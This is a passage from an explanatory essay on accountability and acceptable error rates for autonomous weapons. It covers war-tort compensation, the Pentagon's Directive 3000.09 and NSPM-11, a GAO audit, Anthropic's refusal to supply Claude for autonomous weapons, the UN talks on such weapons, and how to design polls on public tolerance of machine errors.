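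Hathaway thinks more prosecutions would not solve this, because many of the errors come from badly designed procedures rather than from one reckless person. All states have promised in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the Conventions' rules, and she would read this as a duty to find and correct repeated mistakes. She suggests assigning people to argue against a proposed target, filming for perhaps 30 minutes after a strike, and having someone outside the attacking unit investigate. Khan, a journalist, took no part in the proposals for reform.

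Heller's comparison shows that autonomous weapons need not make accountability worse, but it does not show that accountability is good enough now. The weapons might even make it easier to hold people responsible. A soldier may make a particular mistake only once, but 200 guns with the same faulty profile will leave a pattern that commanders can see and have to act on. Seeing that pattern depends on the army keeping the records. When Khan sued for the American assessments, she found that the files for 68 of the 130 incidents in one index were incomplete or missing.

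### Making states pay

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes a system of "war torts", in which states would have to pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful. Bo quotes her view that the law of armed conflict has a built-in accountability gap. Under present law, a state owes reparations only if it has broken a rule. When a lawful attack kills the wrong people, states often make a voluntary payment without admitting liability, but the victims' families have no right to it.

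The families of the six herders would then not need to prove recklessness or work out whether the fault lay with a programmer, a commander or a camera. Fault can be hard to establish because human, equipment and data errors compound one another, as Crootof writes in another passage that Bo quotes. The army would also have a reason to prevent more deaths. Suppose a better camera costs $1 million and would save three lives a year. The camera would pay for itself in eight months if the state had to pay $500,000 for each death, but would take almost 67 years if the state made voluntary payments of $5,000.

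Compensation could not replace criminal law for reckless commanders, because a rich state might prefer to pay and change nothing. Someone independent would also have to decide which deaths a state had caused, often from the state's own records. A state that expected to pay for every civilian it acknowledged killing would have one more reason to record civilians as fighters.

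## What governments and the public accept now

Before a government gives an autonomous weapon to its forces, it can set a limit on how many mistakes the weapon may make, instead of paying compensation for deaths afterwards. The United States has had a policy on such weapons since 2012, but the policy sets no limit on errors and does not require a weapon to perform better than soldiers.

### "Acceptable levels" of error

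The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an updated version of the policy usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has to approve each target, because a commander can use her judgment beforehand, when she chooses the target profile and the area and hours in which the weapon may attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called this one an inadequate response to the risks.

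The realistic tests it calls for must give "sufficient confidence" that, among other things, a weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or ask an operator what to do. A munition with a one-hour limit could not attack a valley based on a report from the day before, though it could still hit the lorry carrying pipes within the hour.

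The directive also requires the military to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The shooting down of the British Tornado would count as one, even though the Patriot's computer applied its criteria as written. But the glossary defines minimising as reducing such attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

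No army could fight if it had to eliminate every risk, so some qualification like this is necessary. But this one is looser than the practicability standard. In the earlier example, a second camera would have cut a munition's wrong attacks from 4 in 1,000 to 2. Officials who considered 4 acceptable could approve the munition without the camera, even if human crews made only 3 wrong attacks in 1,000. Officials could also reject a munition that made fewer mistakes than the crews.

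Two provisions narrow this discretion. Weapons must be tested to a standard that reflects how much harm an unintended attack could do, so a munition for use near a town should face harder tests than a gun for use at sea. The directive also requires an under secretary to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so officials may have set figures elsewhere for particular weapons. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, since the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

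### Who has to approve the weapon

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. They check whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. They also check that someone will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. A substantial change to the software or the intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process when a military need is urgent, although Congress must now be told.

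The directive does not require this review for weapons that defend bases and ships against missiles and other equipment in sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator can intervene. The Phalanx qualifies, and the Patriot seems to as well. The exemption depends on what the military intends the weapon to attack, so a weapon can qualify even if its computer might mistake something else for a missile. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing, which would have to reveal any fault like the Patriot's.

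KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some idea of how the Pentagon follows its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects for a report published in October. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with a 2021 memo on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten approved posts.

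The memo is non-binding guidance, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The 10 projects were also a small sample of more than 300, and not all of them were weapons. But monitoring after deployment is the main way to discover that a battlefield no longer resembles the tests, so three "don't know" answers out of ten is a poor result.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The memorandum did not itself change any of the 2023 requirements, and it does not show whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

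Yearly reviews make sense for software that engineers may retrain every few weeks. But Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried that a rapid rewrite of the rules might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

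Congress was considering its own rules. A Senate committee approved provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version told the Pentagon to update its directive but left more of the detail to the department. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the legislation's prospects uncertain.

American targeting doctrine has also moved towards greater autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision that the Pentagon approved in April. The revision forecasts a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor, and says that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that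 a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice, while the doctrine looks ahead, so the two statements can both be true.

### A supplier that refused

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and was blacklisted as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. A company might refuse because its model makes too many mistakes or because it thinks machines should not choose whom to kill, so the refusal alone does not show how often Claude would misidentify a target. Improving the model would resolve only the first objection.

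Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that American forces deserve the "most reliable AI in the world". That goal does not establish whether any current model is reliable enough to choose targets alone.

The dispute also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. A model that ranks targets in Maven for officers to approve is part of a decision-support system, so a refusal that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to it. Yet its mistakes could kill the same people as an autonomous weapon's if officers approved its suggestions with little checking.

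The June memorandum limits what suppliers can do after a sale. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), nobody may disable, degrade or modify an AI system without prior approval if American forces depend on it. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) adds that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

If a supplier discovered that its model mistakes farmers' feed trailers for rocket launchers, it would need the Pentagon's permission to switch the model off, or even to correct it. The rule has a sensible purpose, because troops could die if a company shut down their software in the middle of a battle. But a slow approval would delay the fix while weapons using the model kept attacking trailers. The Pentagon could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance how quickly it will respond to a reported fault.

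### What the Geneva text left out

International talks have not produced a limit on errors either. The expert group's September text, which contains the definition that Lundgren and Wood criticised, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

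Predictability and reliability are different, and a commander needs to know about both. A gun that fires on every tractor after dark is unreliable at night, but its mistakes are predictable, so she can switch it off at sunset. A classifier that errs once in 1,000 cases for no apparent reason is much more reliable, but she can't predict when it will err.

States still have to know these things even with the two words left out, because a commander who doesn't know what her weapon will hit can hardly take feasible precautions. But a treaty that mentioned reliability would have given states an obvious place to agree on how to test a weapon and what evidence to share. Without that mention, each state can more easily decide for itself how much testing the law requires.

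The group's work went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

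On 21 November 2026, the conference gave the expert group another two years to develop an instrument. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which might be a binding protocol. If consensus keeps failing, the UN General Assembly is another possible forum, according to A News. In October, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

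### New prohibitions or the existing law

The Red Cross wanted negotiations to start at once. A News reports that the Red Cross urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Better engineering could make a weapon predictable enough to avoid the first prohibition, but a weapon that directly targets people would be prohibited however accurate it became.

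The Phalanx would probably fall outside both prohibitions, since it attacks missiles in conditions its crew understands. The checkpoint gun is harder to classify because its target profile describes a vehicle, but the army posts it there to stop the driver. If negotiators counted only what the sensors measure, an army could avoid the ban by writing profiles that describe cars rather than people, but counting everyone likely to be inside would extend the ban to weapons that attack tanks. Negotiators would have to specify which they meant, and they would also need a test for when a weapon becomes too unpredictable.

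Other governments think existing humanitarian law, which already applies to autonomous weapons, is adequate. They argue that using a weapon that can't comply with it is already illegal, so a new treaty would add little. Defenders of existing law can also use Trabucco and Heller's argument that a ban might rule out a future weapon that spares more civilians than human soldiers do. That argument is stronger against a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people than against a ban on unpredictable ones.

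The existing rules set no limit on doubt or error, so a state that accepts all of them can still use a weapon that another state would reject on the same test results. New rules could narrow that disagreement without setting one error limit for every weapon. For example, they could require each state to record a weapon's error rates and the conditions in which it measured them.

### What the public would tolerate

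The number of governments that support a treaty does not show how many mistakes their citizens would accept from a weapon. The experiments in which people identified aircraft with an AI's help measured whether people followed advice, so they do not show this either.

Opinion polls can mislead about whether people hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than soldiers. If pollsters ask whether people approve of these weapons without mentioning accuracy, some will object because they assume that machines make more mistakes. Those people may still be applying the same standard to machines as to soldiers. To test for a stricter standard, researchers have to state the risk of misidentification and vary it separately for weapons with and without a human operator.

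Suppose researchers describe a strike to four randomly chosen groups. They tell each group whether a person or the weapon selects the target, and whether 4 or 2 attacks in 100 hit the wrong people. The table shows three invented sets of results, giving the percentage of each group that approves of the strike.

| Who selects, and wrong attacks per 100 | Same standard | Stricter standard for machines | Objection to machines at any risk |
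|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Person, 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine, 4 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Machine, 2 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

In the middle column, the machine must make half as many mistakes as the person to get the same approval. In the last column, approval of the machine does not depend on its accuracy, as one would expect if most opponents thought killing by machine was wrong in itself. Pollsters could not distinguish these two kinds of opposition without mentioning risk.

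Even a clear survey result would need careful interpretation, because respondents may trust the error figure they are given for the machine less than the one for the person, and so assume a higher risk than the researchers stated. Researchers can check for this by asking respondents afterwards how many mistakes they expected. Respondents may also judge a strike on a distant enemy differently from a gun guarding a road that their own families use.
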